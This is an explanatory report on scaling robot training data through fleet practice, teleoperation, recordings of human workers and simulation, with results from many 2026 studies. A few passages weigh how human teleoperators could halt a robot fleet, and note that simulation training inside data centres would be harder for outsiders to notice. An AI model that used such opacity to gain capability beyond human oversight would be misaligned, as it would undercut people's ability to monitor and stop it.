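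The search raised the success rate of 16 robots packing phones from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the policy instead copied successful attempts chosen at random, the rate fell to 64.2%, so collecting successes was not enough to improve the robots.

A larger fleet also failed less often. With 96 robots instead of 16, and the same practice time per robot, the fleet gained six times as much experience, and its failure rate at packing phones was 1.7% instead of 13.3%. That is a far steeper improvement than scaling laws usually predict for general robot training. But the robots were practising one task on one kind of machine, so the result is little evidence of how fast they would learn unfamiliar work.

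The trained robots beat the human operators on all five tasks, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Clumsy teleoperation therefore doesn't limit how skilled a robot can become, as long as it produces enough successes for the robot to start improving by itself.

The process still needed people to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, watch for danger and put everything back for the next attempt, and the whole fleet stopped during their lunch break. The best policy still failed once in 60 boxes. At two to three minutes a box, a robot working without a break would fail about every two and a half hours.

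### Whether the loop needs useful robots

Robots need some skill before this loop can start. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* the policy copies only successful attempts, so a robot that always failed would have nothing to copy. A fleet of eight robots was also too small, and training with it made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling a stool. Teleoperation provides the data to start with. At Tutor Intelligence, a company in Massachusetts, operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines control 100 robots to produce data for its robot Sonny. Co-founder Josh Gruenstein told the Miami Herald that the aim is to give Sonny enough initial skill to go to work.

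A robot that succeeds 80% of the time can learn quickly in a laboratory, but few factories would let it stop a production line on one attempt in five. CAICT finds that working robots return data only from small trials, because factories need speed and reliability and homes raise problems of privacy and safety. Zheng Xiaodan, who runs the robotics business of JD.com's retail arm, said that the company has more than 3,600 warehouses with plenty of work for robots, but that the robots still had to become faster and more accurate through testing on the job (Yang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *从炫技到干活 从分歧到共识*).

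Robots need less skill to be useful at work if employers give them easy tasks. A robot that sorts parcels can set aside any it fails to grip for a person to handle later. Such robots can collect data without general skill, as Ambi Robotics' package-sorting machines already do.

Once useful robots are common, 100,000 of them working nonstop could collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in one year. About 180,000 could do it by working 16 hours a day for 300 days, and some companies plan to build more robots than that in a year. The shortage is therefore most severe before robots become useful and could shrink quickly afterwards. By the time it shrank, people would have seen well over 100,000 robots arrive in workplaces, but they would have less time to respond.

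### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the longest-running test of learning from data that machines collect at work. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo had recorded 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

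At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 127 million miles of driving takes about six million hours, more than half the Chinese target of ten million hours for general-purpose robots. A car controls only its direction and speed and has to avoid contact, whereas a robot hand has many more joints and has to touch things in the right way. Ten million hours therefore looks low for general manual skill.

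A test car with a safety driver can practise on public roads from the first day, but Waymo needed extremely high reliability before it could remove the driver, because a serious error can kill someone. Errors in many manual jobs are easier to correct. A robot that drops a towel, for example, can pick it up. Robots should therefore be able to do these jobs alone, and begin collecting data in large amounts, at a much lower standard of reliability.

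Waymo took eleven years to get from its first project to a public service, which shows that a well-funded company with early prototypes on the road can still need a decade to launch. Those years also included building sensors, maps and safety tests, so they do not measure how long data takes to gather. Data collection continues after the service opens. The Beijing project manager compared robot training to map-making, in which test drivers have to record cities again because streets change.

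### Who is in control during teleoperation

Some companies sell teleoperation as a service. In 2026 a humanoid robot from the San Francisco company Gatsby cleaned an American home while a person in Mexico controlled it throughout, according to the Miami Herald. Counting robots in homes and factories could therefore lead people to overestimate how much AI systems can do by themselves.

Teleoperation sessions also produce recordings that can be used to train robots to work without an operator. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects hundreds of operators to watch over working robots and take control when something goes wrong. As the robots improve, each operator can look after more of them. If 100,000 robots each needed help 1% of the time, about 1,000 operators on duty could handle them.

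Those 1,000 people could still halt most of the fleet within a day by all stopping work at once, if each robot needed help at least once a day. That protection would last only until the robots could deal with their own failures or an AI system could do the operators' job.

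## Training robots on recordings of people

Developers can also record physical skill without a robot. They can give people hand-held or worn grippers that resemble a robot's and record how the grippers move. Or they can collect egocentric video, filmed from a person's own viewpoint as they work, usually with a head-mounted camera, and estimate from it how the hands move. With either method, the amount of data depends on how many people take part rather than how many robots exist.

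### From a human hand to a robot's

Recordings made with a hand-held gripper are fairly easy to convert into robot movements. The person squeezes a pair of jaws to pick things up while a camera films the scene, and software works out the gripper's position, angle and opening at each moment. A robot with similar jaws can then calculate the joint angles it needs to follow the same path. Because the person has to use two jaws instead of five fingers, the recordings mostly show grasps that the robot can copy.

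Robot arms differ in length and mounting, so Xiaomi's robotics team describes each movement relative to the gripper's current position (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026). Moving five centimetres forward then produces the same numbers for a hand-held gripper as for any robot arm. Using an AI model to describe what changed in each short segment of the recordings let the team label more than 100,000 hours in about two weeks.

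Egocentric video takes more steps:

1. Software estimates how the camera moved, to separate the movement of the hands from that of the head.
2. It locates 21 points on each hand in three dimensions, including the wrist and the finger joints.
3. It expresses the wrist's path relative to the camera, so that each movement matches what the person could see.
4. It converts the shape of the hand into a command for a robot's gripper or fingers.

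For a simple gripper, *Open-HumanWAM* bases the last step on the distance *d* between the tips of the thumb and index finger. If that distance is *d*₀ when the hand is closed and *d*₁ when it is open, the gripper's opening is *g* = (*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀), limited to between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). If *d*₀ is 1 cm and *d*₁ is 11 cm, the gripper is half open when the fingertips are 6 cm apart.

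A robot hand with fingers needs an angle for every joint. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for the angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best match the human hand's posture within the robot's limits.

Much of the footage is unsuitable. *Open-HumanWAM* started with about 104,000 hours of video and kept 50,000, after removing clips in which the hands left the frame, their estimated positions jumped, or they barely moved.

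### What the conversion loses

Ordinary video doesn't record force, so a hand resting on an egg can look the same as a hand about to crush it. The fingers also often hide the point of contact. A person using a handheld gripper can feel the object's resistance, which people who steer robots remotely often cannot. Generalist, a robotics company that collects data with wearable devices, gives this as one reason why its recordings are faster and more fluid than teleoperation. But unless the device measures force, the recording of the movement leaves out what the person felt.

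Human and robot bodies also differ. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of describing hand movement. Policies that learned only the path of the wrist often held tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Adding the positions of the fingertips helped with some tasks, but small errors produced implausible finger postures. A full set of joint angles gave the most consistent results.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each kind of information in human video improved a robot's performance. The robot attempted four tasks 20 times each: tidying a tabletop, dealing cards, preparing fruit juice and picking up eggs. It succeeded in 40 of the 80 attempts when trained without human video, and in 42 when trained with the video images alone. Adding arm movements to the training data raised this to 45, and adding finger movements raised it to 52.

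Those steps are small enough to be partly chance, but *Open-HumanWAM* supports the same conclusion. It used human video for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before any robot demonstrations. In simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, robots succeeded 13.0% of the time after pretraining on images alone, and 34.8% when half of the video also included estimated hand movements. The movements seem to matter more than the images.

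### The large collections

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The collection was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, when the company released its next model, GEN-1, it had passed 500,000 hours.

Generalist pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of data and then trained them on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. The error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the number of recorded movement sequences. Success on real robots also rose with the amount of pretraining, but the highest success rates, up to 99%, required more than 550 hours of further data on the tasks themselves.

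GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task. Its pretraining included no robot data, so it had to learn both the task and the robot's body from that hour. Generalist says average success rose from 64% to 99%, which matches the average across the three tasks for which it published comparisons.

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
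| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task. GEN-1 also benefited from more computation, reinforcement learning and new kinds of human guidance, so the rise from 64% to 99% doesn't show what the extra recordings contributed. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence because both figures come from GEN-0, first without pretraining and then with it.

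Xiaomi ran a more general test of a model it released in July 2026. The model learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers, then from about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data, including 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own robots. The four test jobs were putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The robots had practised these jobs, but never in the test rooms or with the test objects, and they received no extra training for them.

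Xiaomi tested the effect of the human recordings with at most 20,000 hours of them, because larger experiments would have required too much computation. Average success was 26% without the recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. The last doubling added only six percentage points, though success was still rising. The effect of the other 80,000 hours remains unclear.

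The model also learned new tasks from fewer than ten hours of data per task on average. It succeeded in 75% of attempts at packing phones, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing boxes. Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 succeeded in 40% with the same data. Xiaomi also ran these tests, with ten attempts per task.

### Controlled tests of human video

Commercial models usually change in several ways at once, but controlled studies vary only the human data and keep the model, the robot training and the tests the same.

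Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of egocentric video. They then gave each model teleoperated demonstrations of five difficult tasks, usually 100 per task. The tasks included separating a single card from a deck and moving liquid between two tubes with a syringe. The average score on real robots, which included credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 out of 1 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

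As the amount of video (*D*) increased, the models' error in predicting people's hand movements (*L*) fell, almost exactly following *L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*. The paper defines *D* as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, well within the range tested. The formula makes sense only if *D* is in thousands of hours.

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared equal hours of human video and robot recordings as training data. They pretrained the same model on 100 to 5,000 hours of either, then trained it on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks and measured its error in predicting a robot's recorded movements. With human video, the error fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours (*L* = *a* − *b* ln *D*, where *L* is the error and *D* is the hours of video).

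On the 15 tasks, human video and robot data did about equally well, with errors of 0.0067 and 0.0071 at 5,000 hours. On 25 other tasks, the error with human video fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204 as the hours increased, while the error with robot data stayed near 0.025. The paper also reports gains of 52.5 and 90 percentage points in success on real robots, but these are relative to a model that had no such pretraining, so they don't show how human video compares with robot data.

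*Open-HumanWAM*, by many of the same researchers, repeated the comparison using success rates in simulation. Against unfamiliar backgrounds, the robot succeeded 52.3% of the time after training on 5,000 hours of human video and 45.6% after training on 5,000 hours of robot data. Even with 1,000 hours of human video, it succeeded 48.2% of the time. But at 100 hours, robot data was slightly better.

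Much of the video's advantage probably comes from its variety. It showed people working in many places, while the robot recordings came largely from fixed workstations and scripted tasks. Robot data from thousands of homes might work as well, but it would cost far more to collect.

Another experiment in *Open-HumanWAM* supports this explanation. The researchers started with two 100-hour sets of video, one covering 62 tasks and the other 2,288, and enlarged both until they became the same 5,000-hour collection. The narrow set gained more from each enlargement, which the paper presents as a reason to add variety along with hours. But since both sets ended as the same collection, the narrow one must also have started lower, so variety was already valuable at 100 hours. Judging by the fitted lines, the initial gap was roughly eight percentage points against unfamiliar backgrounds.

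*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* tested card dealing and egg picking after training with different amounts of human video, from none to 7,831 hours in four equal steps. The robot data and amount of training stayed the same. Success rose at every step, from 50% to 65% overall. The paper does not fit a formula to these results.

Dyna Robotics (2026) ran a much larger test. The company announced in August that it had trained a model on over a million hours of first-person video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, an article about the model, reports the company's results on 14 tasks after further training on robots. The overall score was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

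### What another tenfold increase would buy

*Open-HumanWAM* reports a log-linear law in which each tenfold increase in human video adds a fixed number of percentage points to the success rate. It tests two designs, the second of which generates a short video of what should happen next and then works out the movements that would produce it. The table extends each design's trend by one more tenfold increase in video. The second design's gain per tenfold increase comes from its results at 100 and 50,000 hours.

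| Design and test scenes | Hours so far | Success so far | Gain per tenfold, in points | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, same scenes as in training | 10,000 | 80.0% | 4.4 | 84.4% |
| First design, new backgrounds | 10,000 | 58.1% | 15.9 | 74.0% |
| Second design, new backgrounds | 50,000 | 73.2% | 8.9 | 82.1% |
| Second design, with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height | 50,000 | 42.9% | 7.9 | 50.8% |

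If this trend continues, a robot trained on half a million hours of video would still fail about half the time in the most varied scenes. Neither this figure nor the more encouraging ones are reliable predictions.

The trend lines cannot continue indefinitely. The formula in *EgoScale* gives an error of zero at about three million hours of recordings, which is impossible. If its robots' average score kept rising at the same rate, it would pass the maximum of 1 before 200,000 hours.

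Better methods can also help more than extra data. With 100 hours of video, the second design in *Open-HumanWAM* succeeded 49.1% of the time against new backgrounds, compared with 25.2% for the first. Based on the first design's trend, it would have needed about 32 times as much video to improve by the same amount. Altering the colours and brightness of the robot's training images may help even more. In two runs with the same 1,000 hours of video, success in the most varied scenes was 28.6% without these changes and 54.1% with them, although the paper does not present the runs as a direct comparison.

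Averages can also hide sudden jumps that extrapolating from earlier results would miss. Dyna's robot never turned the key of a lockbox after training on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 hours of video, but it succeeded 90% of the time after a million hours.

Success rates in simulation may also overstate or understate how well a real robot performs. *Open-HumanWAM* includes a small test on four real tasks, including folding towels and stacking paper cups. When the researchers changed the tablecloth and lighting, a robot trained without human video succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts, and one pretrained on 50,000 hours of it succeeded in 27. This confirms a large benefit when surroundings change, but provides little evidence about skills the robot has never practised.

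### Whether video holds enough detail

Goldberg objects that video of people lacks the detail that dexterous work needs. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*. They trained models on 300 to 30,000 hours of video to predict what a person would see next, given the person's movements, and measured how closely the predicted hands and objects overlapped with the real ones.

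The models learned to place the hands accurately but were much less accurate with the objects. In one example, the hands were almost exactly in the right place, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. In the researchers' basic comparison, a hundredfold increase in video raised the object score by at most 0.14, and the highest score the measuring method allows is about 0.90. Changing the training to concentrate on moving objects helped, but a large gap remained.

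A robot can look again and correct itself, so it does not have to predict exactly how paper will fold. Tests on robots are therefore more relevant to Goldberg's objection, and their results are mixed. *Open-HumanWAM* added about 46,000 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data and tested the resulting policy on 20 real tasks without demonstrations of any of them. Adding the video raised average success from 20.0% to 30.5%. But with or without it, the robot never managed to plug in a cable, open a hardcover book or put an object inside a closed drawer.

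Delicate work looks more achievable with some robot data for the task. GEN-1 packed phones, and Dyna's robot turned a key. Zheng and colleagues gave their model about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings made with matching cameras. It could then learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. Models that lacked either the large video collection or the matched recordings failed.

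Goldberg's objection is strongest against raw video used alone. Estimating finger movements recovers some of the missing detail, and a few hours of data from a robot can supply more. The evidence is weakest for tasks that depend on judging force, which include much repair and assembly work. A robot's success at folding shirts does not show that it could free a seized bolt without breaking it.

### Cameras and willing workers

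The speed of data collection now depends much less on robots. An hour of recording still takes an hour to make, but people are already doing the work, and a camera costs far less than a robot with an operator. *HumanScale* lists a public collection of about 100,000 hours from 14,228 factory workers, an average of about seven hours each. If that many workers wore cameras for seven hours a day, they would record ten million hours in about 100 working days.

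A million workers recording eight hours a day would reach Goldberg's 876 million hours in 110 days. Collecting the same amount by teleoperation would occupy nearly 1.5 million robots for a year. If filtering removed half of the video, as in *Open-HumanWAM*, the workers would need 220 days. They would also have to agree to be filmed, possibly to train machines that could replace them, and their employers and customers would have to allow it.

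Robots still have to supply some of the data, but a small fleet could do so. CAICT's figures imply that one robot records 600 useful hours a year. At that rate, 12 robots could record Xiaomi's 7,200 hours in a year. If 10,000 tasks each needed one hour of data, as with GEN-1, 17 robots could record it all in a year. Harder tasks would need more data, and a new type of robot might need new recordings.

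Human video also makes each robot demonstration more useful. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a simulated robot trained on 5,000 hours of human video and five demonstrations per task did better with new backgrounds than one trained on 50 demonstrations and no video. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* reports that its model, trained on a quarter of the robot demonstrations, outperformed π0.5 trained on all of them, though the two models also differ in design.

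Training robots on recordings of people weakens the premise that physical data must be slow to gather. It also removes some of the warning that a data shortage might provide, because companies can gather most of the data while capable robots are still rare. Once a policy works, they can copy it to every compatible robot already built.

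## Training in simulation and the gap to reality

Robots can also practise in simulation, where a computer can run thousands of them at once. Experience then accumulates faster than it would in the real world, and nobody has to wear a camera or steer a machine for each hour of it. But a policy may learn things in simulation that do not work on a real robot.

### How a simulated robot learns

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move. It stores the position and speed of every part of the robot and its surroundings, adds up the forces on each part, and works out where everything will be a fraction of a second later. In a simple version, an object of mass *m* with position *x* and speed *v*, pushed by a force *F* for a short time Δ*t*, gets the new values

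*v*′ = *v* + (*F*/*m*)Δ*t* and *x*′ = *x* + *v*′Δ*t*.

The program repeats this calculation to move the scene forward. Shorter steps are more accurate but need more computation. An object that falls for one second should drop 4.9 metres. With steps of a tenth of a second the formula gives 5.4 metres, and with steps of a hundredth it gives 4.95 but takes ten times as many calculations.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such a simulator to teach a four-legged robot to walk by trial and error:

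1. The program places about 4,000 copies of the robot on slopes, stairs and rough ground, and tells each one which way to go and how fast.
2. Fifty times a second, the policy receives each robot's joint positions, its speed and the height of the ground around it. It answers with a target position for every joint.
3. The simulator calculates the resulting movement, and a formula turns it into a reward. Following the command earns points, while jerky movements and collisions lose them.
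4. After about half a second of simulated time, the training program adjusts the policy so that movements that led to higher rewards become more likely.
5. Robots that fall start again. Those that cross their patch of ground move to a harder one.

Training increases the expected total reward, *J* = E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ], where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps (two seconds) later counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The policy can therefore learn to give up a little reward now, for example by slowing down before a stair, to avoid a fall.

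If 4,096 simulated robots each run at real-time speed, they gather 4,096 days of experience in a day, or about 11 years. About 8,900 such simulations could produce Goldberg's 100,000 years in a day. Rudin and colleagues came fairly close to 11 years a day on a single graphics card. Their robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty. The 1,500 updates in the longer session amount to about 35 days of combined practice, so a full day at that pace would supply nearly seven years.

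Handling objects can be much slower to simulate than walking, so the enormous speed advantage of simulated walking does not automatically extend to other work. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated demonstrations in which a humanoid walks to an object, picks it up and puts it somewhere else. Even with eight graphics cards, they collected successful demonstrations only 1.8 times as fast as one person steering a real robot, partly because two-thirds or more of the simulated attempts failed. Simulation still saved labour, since they generated 4,800 demonstrations from 45 human ones.

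### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, measure it as |*J*(simulation) − *J*(reality)|, the difference between the policy's total reward in simulation and in reality. They distinguish this gap from the differences in physics and images that cause it. A simulator can be wrong in many ways without reducing the robot's performance if the policy copes with the errors.

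Contact between objects is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real surfaces give way under pressure, and the friction between them changes as they slide. To save computation, simulators often model contact at only a few points and with a simple friction rule, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality. Most robot simulators also assume that objects are rigid, which is a poor description of cloth, cables and food.

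A real robot also behaves differently from a simulated one. A simulated motor usually delivers the requested force at once, while a real motor lags and its gears have some play. A real robot's maximum force also falls as its battery drains. Real sensor errors depend on lighting, temperature and the surface in view, but many simulators only add random noise of a fixed size. Simulations also leave out some things entirely, such as dirt on the floor or a worn joint.

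Learning by trial and error can worsen the effects of a simulator's mistakes, because a policy may exploit them. If the simulated floor grips slightly too well, the policy may learn a fast stride that earns a high reward in simulation but makes the real robot fall over.

### The remedies and what they cost

In domain randomisation, developers vary the simulator's settings at random so that the policy has to work under many conditions, one of which may resemble reality. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to its readings and shoved it every ten seconds. Developers who use this method don't have to measure the real world exactly, but they still have to choose what to vary and by how much. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can take a lot of human effort. A policy trained for many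 kinds of floor may also move more cautiously than the real floor requires.

Another approach is to fit the simulator to measurements of the real robot. Developers can send the same commands to the real and simulated machines, compare the movements, and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until the movements match. Similarly, Rudin and colleagues used a neural network to predict the force from each of their robot's springy motors, which were too complicated to describe with simple equations. Fitting requires access to the robot and may need repeating as parts wear.

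Tuning a simulator's physics doesn't always help. Maddukuri and colleagues tried it for a task in which a humanoid moved a cup, and the success rate was 95% with or without the tuning. Matching the simulated camera to the real one mattered much more. Success fell to 70% when the camera was in the wrong place.

Developers can also train on simulated and real examples together, which Maddukuri and colleagues studied. This approach works with a cruder simulator, but it still requires some real data and a good ratio of simulated to real examples. In the cup task, training worked best when 99% of the examples were simulated. At higher proportions, up to 99.9%, the success rate fell to as low as 60%.

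### Walking and handling

Policies for walking and acrobatics now transfer from simulation to real robots with little or no further training. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training a humanoid to walk, controlling all its joints, in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a real humanoid went up and down stairs in 20 out of 20 attempts and crossed a deep gap in 8 out of 10. In simulation, the success rate was almost 100% for going up stairs, going down stairs and crossing the gap.

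Another humanoid climbed high walls and ran over courses with several obstacles in *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026). In November, *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026) reported that a robot with no real-world training succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at single obstacles and 4 of 5 on mixed courses. The robot also succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts at obstacles with heights outside its training range, though only by one to three centimetres.

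Results for handling objects vary far more. The best of five policies in *AffordSim* (2026), trained only on simulated data, succeeded in 25% of real attempts overall and in one attempt out of ten at hanging a mug on a rack. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% with about 800 simulated demonstrations per task.

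Policies trained on larger and more varied simulated datasets have done much better. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a policy trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, which picked up objects and put them elsewhere in 79.2% of real attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2% of attempts in the same tests. But a policy trained in the same way as MolmoB0T's to pull doors open succeeded in 77.7% of attempts in simulation and only two of nine on real doors, partly because of hardware faults.

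By November 2026, training in simulation was enough for some fairly intricate tasks. *SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot to hang up mugs, place pots on a cooker and put chargers in a drawer. The robot scored above 96% on each task with real objects it had never seen. Hanging a mug had been *AffordSim*'s worst task seven months earlier, though the comparison is imperfect because *SimScale* concentrated on three tasks and used different robots.

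Walking is easier to learn in simulation than handling objects, for several reasons. The most important body to simulate is the robot's own, which its makers can measure once, whereas a hand has to deal with thousands of objects of unknown weight and slipperiness. The ground is usually hard, and a walking policy can steer by the height of the terrain without interpreting colour images, which are difficult to simulate realistically. A foot that lands two centimetres off target often does no harm, because the next step can correct it, but a hand that makes the same error may miss a mug's handle.

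Yang and colleagues measured both skills in the same attempts. Their humanoid had to walk to a table, pick up a banana and place it in a basket. The results table shows how many of 20 real-world attempts reached each stage. One set of demonstrations came from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had the same human examples and full access to the simulator.

| Training data | Walked to the table | Picked up the banana | Placed it in the basket |
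|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 simulated demonstrations | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 800 simulated demonstrations | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| 100 simulated demonstrations by GPT-6 Astra | 17 | 4 | 4 |

The robot trained on real data was just as bad at picking up the banana as the one trained on the same number of simulated demonstrations. Much of the difference between walking and handling objects therefore has nothing to do with simulation. A low success rate on a real robot is not by itself evidence of a large sim-to-real gap. The policy trained on 100 simulated demonstrations succeeded only 35% of the time in reality, but its success rate in simulation was only 39%.

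Realistic images mattered more for handling objects than for walking. When Yang and colleagues used ordinary computer graphics in place of a detailed reconstruction of the room, the robot still walked to the table in 18 of 20 attempts but picked up the banana in only 3.

### Does simulation cut the need for real data 100-fold?

Maddukuri and colleagues compared policies trained on real demonstrations alone with policies that also learned from simulation. They used 50 real demonstrations for each of three tasks with a single robot arm in a kitchen, and 20 real demonstrations for each of three other tasks with a humanoid at a table. The tasks included moving groceries to a sink, closing a cabinet door and pouring.

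They added two kinds of simulated data. "Digital cousins" were rough copies of the real tasks, with the same robot and the same types of object. People recorded 100 demonstrations per task in simulation for the arm and 10 for the humanoid, and software adapted these to new object positions to make 10,000 for the arm and 1,000 for the humanoid. The other kind was a ready-made collection of other simulated tasks, with 60,000 demonstrations for the arm and 10,000 for the humanoid.

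| Training data | Average success on six real tasks |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 45.3% |
| Real and ready-made simulation | 76.8% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

A good part of this improvement came from closing the door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average rises from 52.4% to 79.8%. The humanoid also received half marks for picking up an object without placing it. The benefit is still large, and it extended to unfamiliar objects. When the researchers replaced the humanoid's red cup with new objects and cups of other colours, success was 10% with real data alone and 80% with digital cousins added.

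Paxton's 100-fold figure comes from this study. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, he assumes that the researchers turned 10 real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones. But people recorded those 10 demonstrations in simulation, and the humanoid also needed its 20 real ones. The factor of 100 measures how much software multiplied the simulated demonstrations, and is little guide to how many real ones they replaced.

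A better test is how many real demonstrations would give the same success without simulation. The paper's appendix has some evidence from a task that required both of the humanoid's hands. Fifty real demonstrations gave 15% success, 100 gave 30%, and 50 combined with 1,000 simulated ones gave 50%. Simulation therefore cut the real data needed by more than half. If each doubling of real data continued to add 15 percentage points, reaching 50% without simulation would take about 250 demonstrations, five times as many. If each extra 50 demonstrations added 15 points, it would take about 167, a little over three times as many.

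The cabinet door task gives another lower limit. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 80% of the time, while one trained on 50 real demonstrations plus simulation data succeeded 100% of the time. Both results are far below 100-fold, but they don't rule it out, because nobody collected enough real demonstrations to match the policies trained on both real and simulated data.

For some tasks, even 100-fold is too low. Dai and colleagues used no real training data, and their policies beat others trained on 60 real demonstrations per task by 30% on average. Yang and colleagues found that adding real data could even lower performance. Their policies averaged 66.7% across three tasks after training on 800 simulated demonstrations per task, and 53.3% when 100 real ones were added, probably because simulated and real images look different. In a small test, replacing the simulated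 images with real ones of the same movements raised the success of a policy trained on both kinds of data from 6 out of 10 to 10 out of 10.

Simulation saves very little real-world data for tasks involving objects that simulators reproduce poorly. *MolmoB0T* covers only rigid and jointed objects because its simulator cannot reproduce other kinds accurately enough. Maddukuri and colleagues report the same problem with liquids and soft objects, and their pouring task used a ping-pong ball in a cup instead of a liquid.

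A single reduction factor for all robot work is therefore misleading. If a share *f* of the real data robots need concerns things nobody can simulate, and simulation replaces the rest, the need for real data falls by a factor of 1/*f*. A 100-fold reduction would require simulation to cover 99% of what robots must learn, while Paxton's more cautious tenfold reduction requires 90%. Handling cloth, food, cables, liquids and worn machinery seems likely to make up more than 1% of physical work, so tenfold is more believable with present simulators.

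### What a more capable AI could change

AI agents have begun to build simulated scenes, a task that used to take skilled people a long time. In *Zero-HLM*, an agent turned smartphone pictures of a room into a working simulation with seven objects and a cabinet that opens. This took about seven hours and cost $23. The agent chose viewpoints from which to compare the simulation with the real room, then checked that doors swung and dropped objects fell.

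Dai and colleagues automated more of the process. One agent studied pictures of mugs online and wrote a program that could generate endless variations by changing the height, width and handle shape. A second agent looked for common kinds of mug that the program could not produce, and a third rejected faulty ones, such as mugs that could not hang because their handles were not closed loops. Other agents adapted one human demonstration, recorded in simulation, to each new mug. As the number of generated objects per task rose from 10 to 160 and the demonstrations from 1,000 to 16,000, the average score on real robots rose from 57.6% to more than 96%.

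Dai and colleagues then left more of the work to a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, giving it the same human demonstration and letting it write its own programs for each task. The programs succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation, but policies trained on them failed almost entirely on real robots. The simulated robots had paused for no reason, moved at uneven speeds, and often reached for objects that their wrist cameras could not see.

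A more capable AI could probably avoid those mistakes, since none of them depends on an unknown fact about the physical world. It could also write faster simulators and better approximations of cloth or friction. Video simulators that learn from recordings may help where nobody has good equations. If agents can build a new scene for $23, 10,000 scenes would cost $230,000, far less than collecting equally varied data with real robots.

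An AI could not work out the unmeasured properties of real objects through intelligence alone. To measure the friction between a box and a board, for example, someone can tilt the board until the box begins to slide. The coefficient of friction is the tangent of that angle, or about 0.5 at 27 degrees. The test takes a minute, but a person or a robot has to tilt the board. A photograph of the box may suggest a likely range, but it cannot show whether the box is half empty or the surface has become greasy.

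Such measurements require much less physical work than recording thousands of demonstrations. Aljalbout and colleagues describe robots that first handle an object to discover its properties and then plan the task in simulation, and others that infer conditions from how their own bodies respond. A policy trained under enough different conditions may work without exact values. The difficulty is greatest when each item is different and a wrong guess causes damage, as in repairing old machinery.

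An AI would also need to test its policies on real robots. GPT-6 Astra's programs looked excellent until Dai and colleagues tried the resulting policies in the real world, and their study took more than 5,000 real attempts. At two minutes each, 5,000 attempts would take about 170 hours, or roughly two working days for ten robots. Physical testing might therefore delay an AI by days or weeks for tasks that simulators represent well. Training in simulation would also be harder for outsiders to notice than a data-collection campaign with thousands of robots or camera-wearing workers, because most of it would take place inside a data centre.

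## World models as a substitute for real practice

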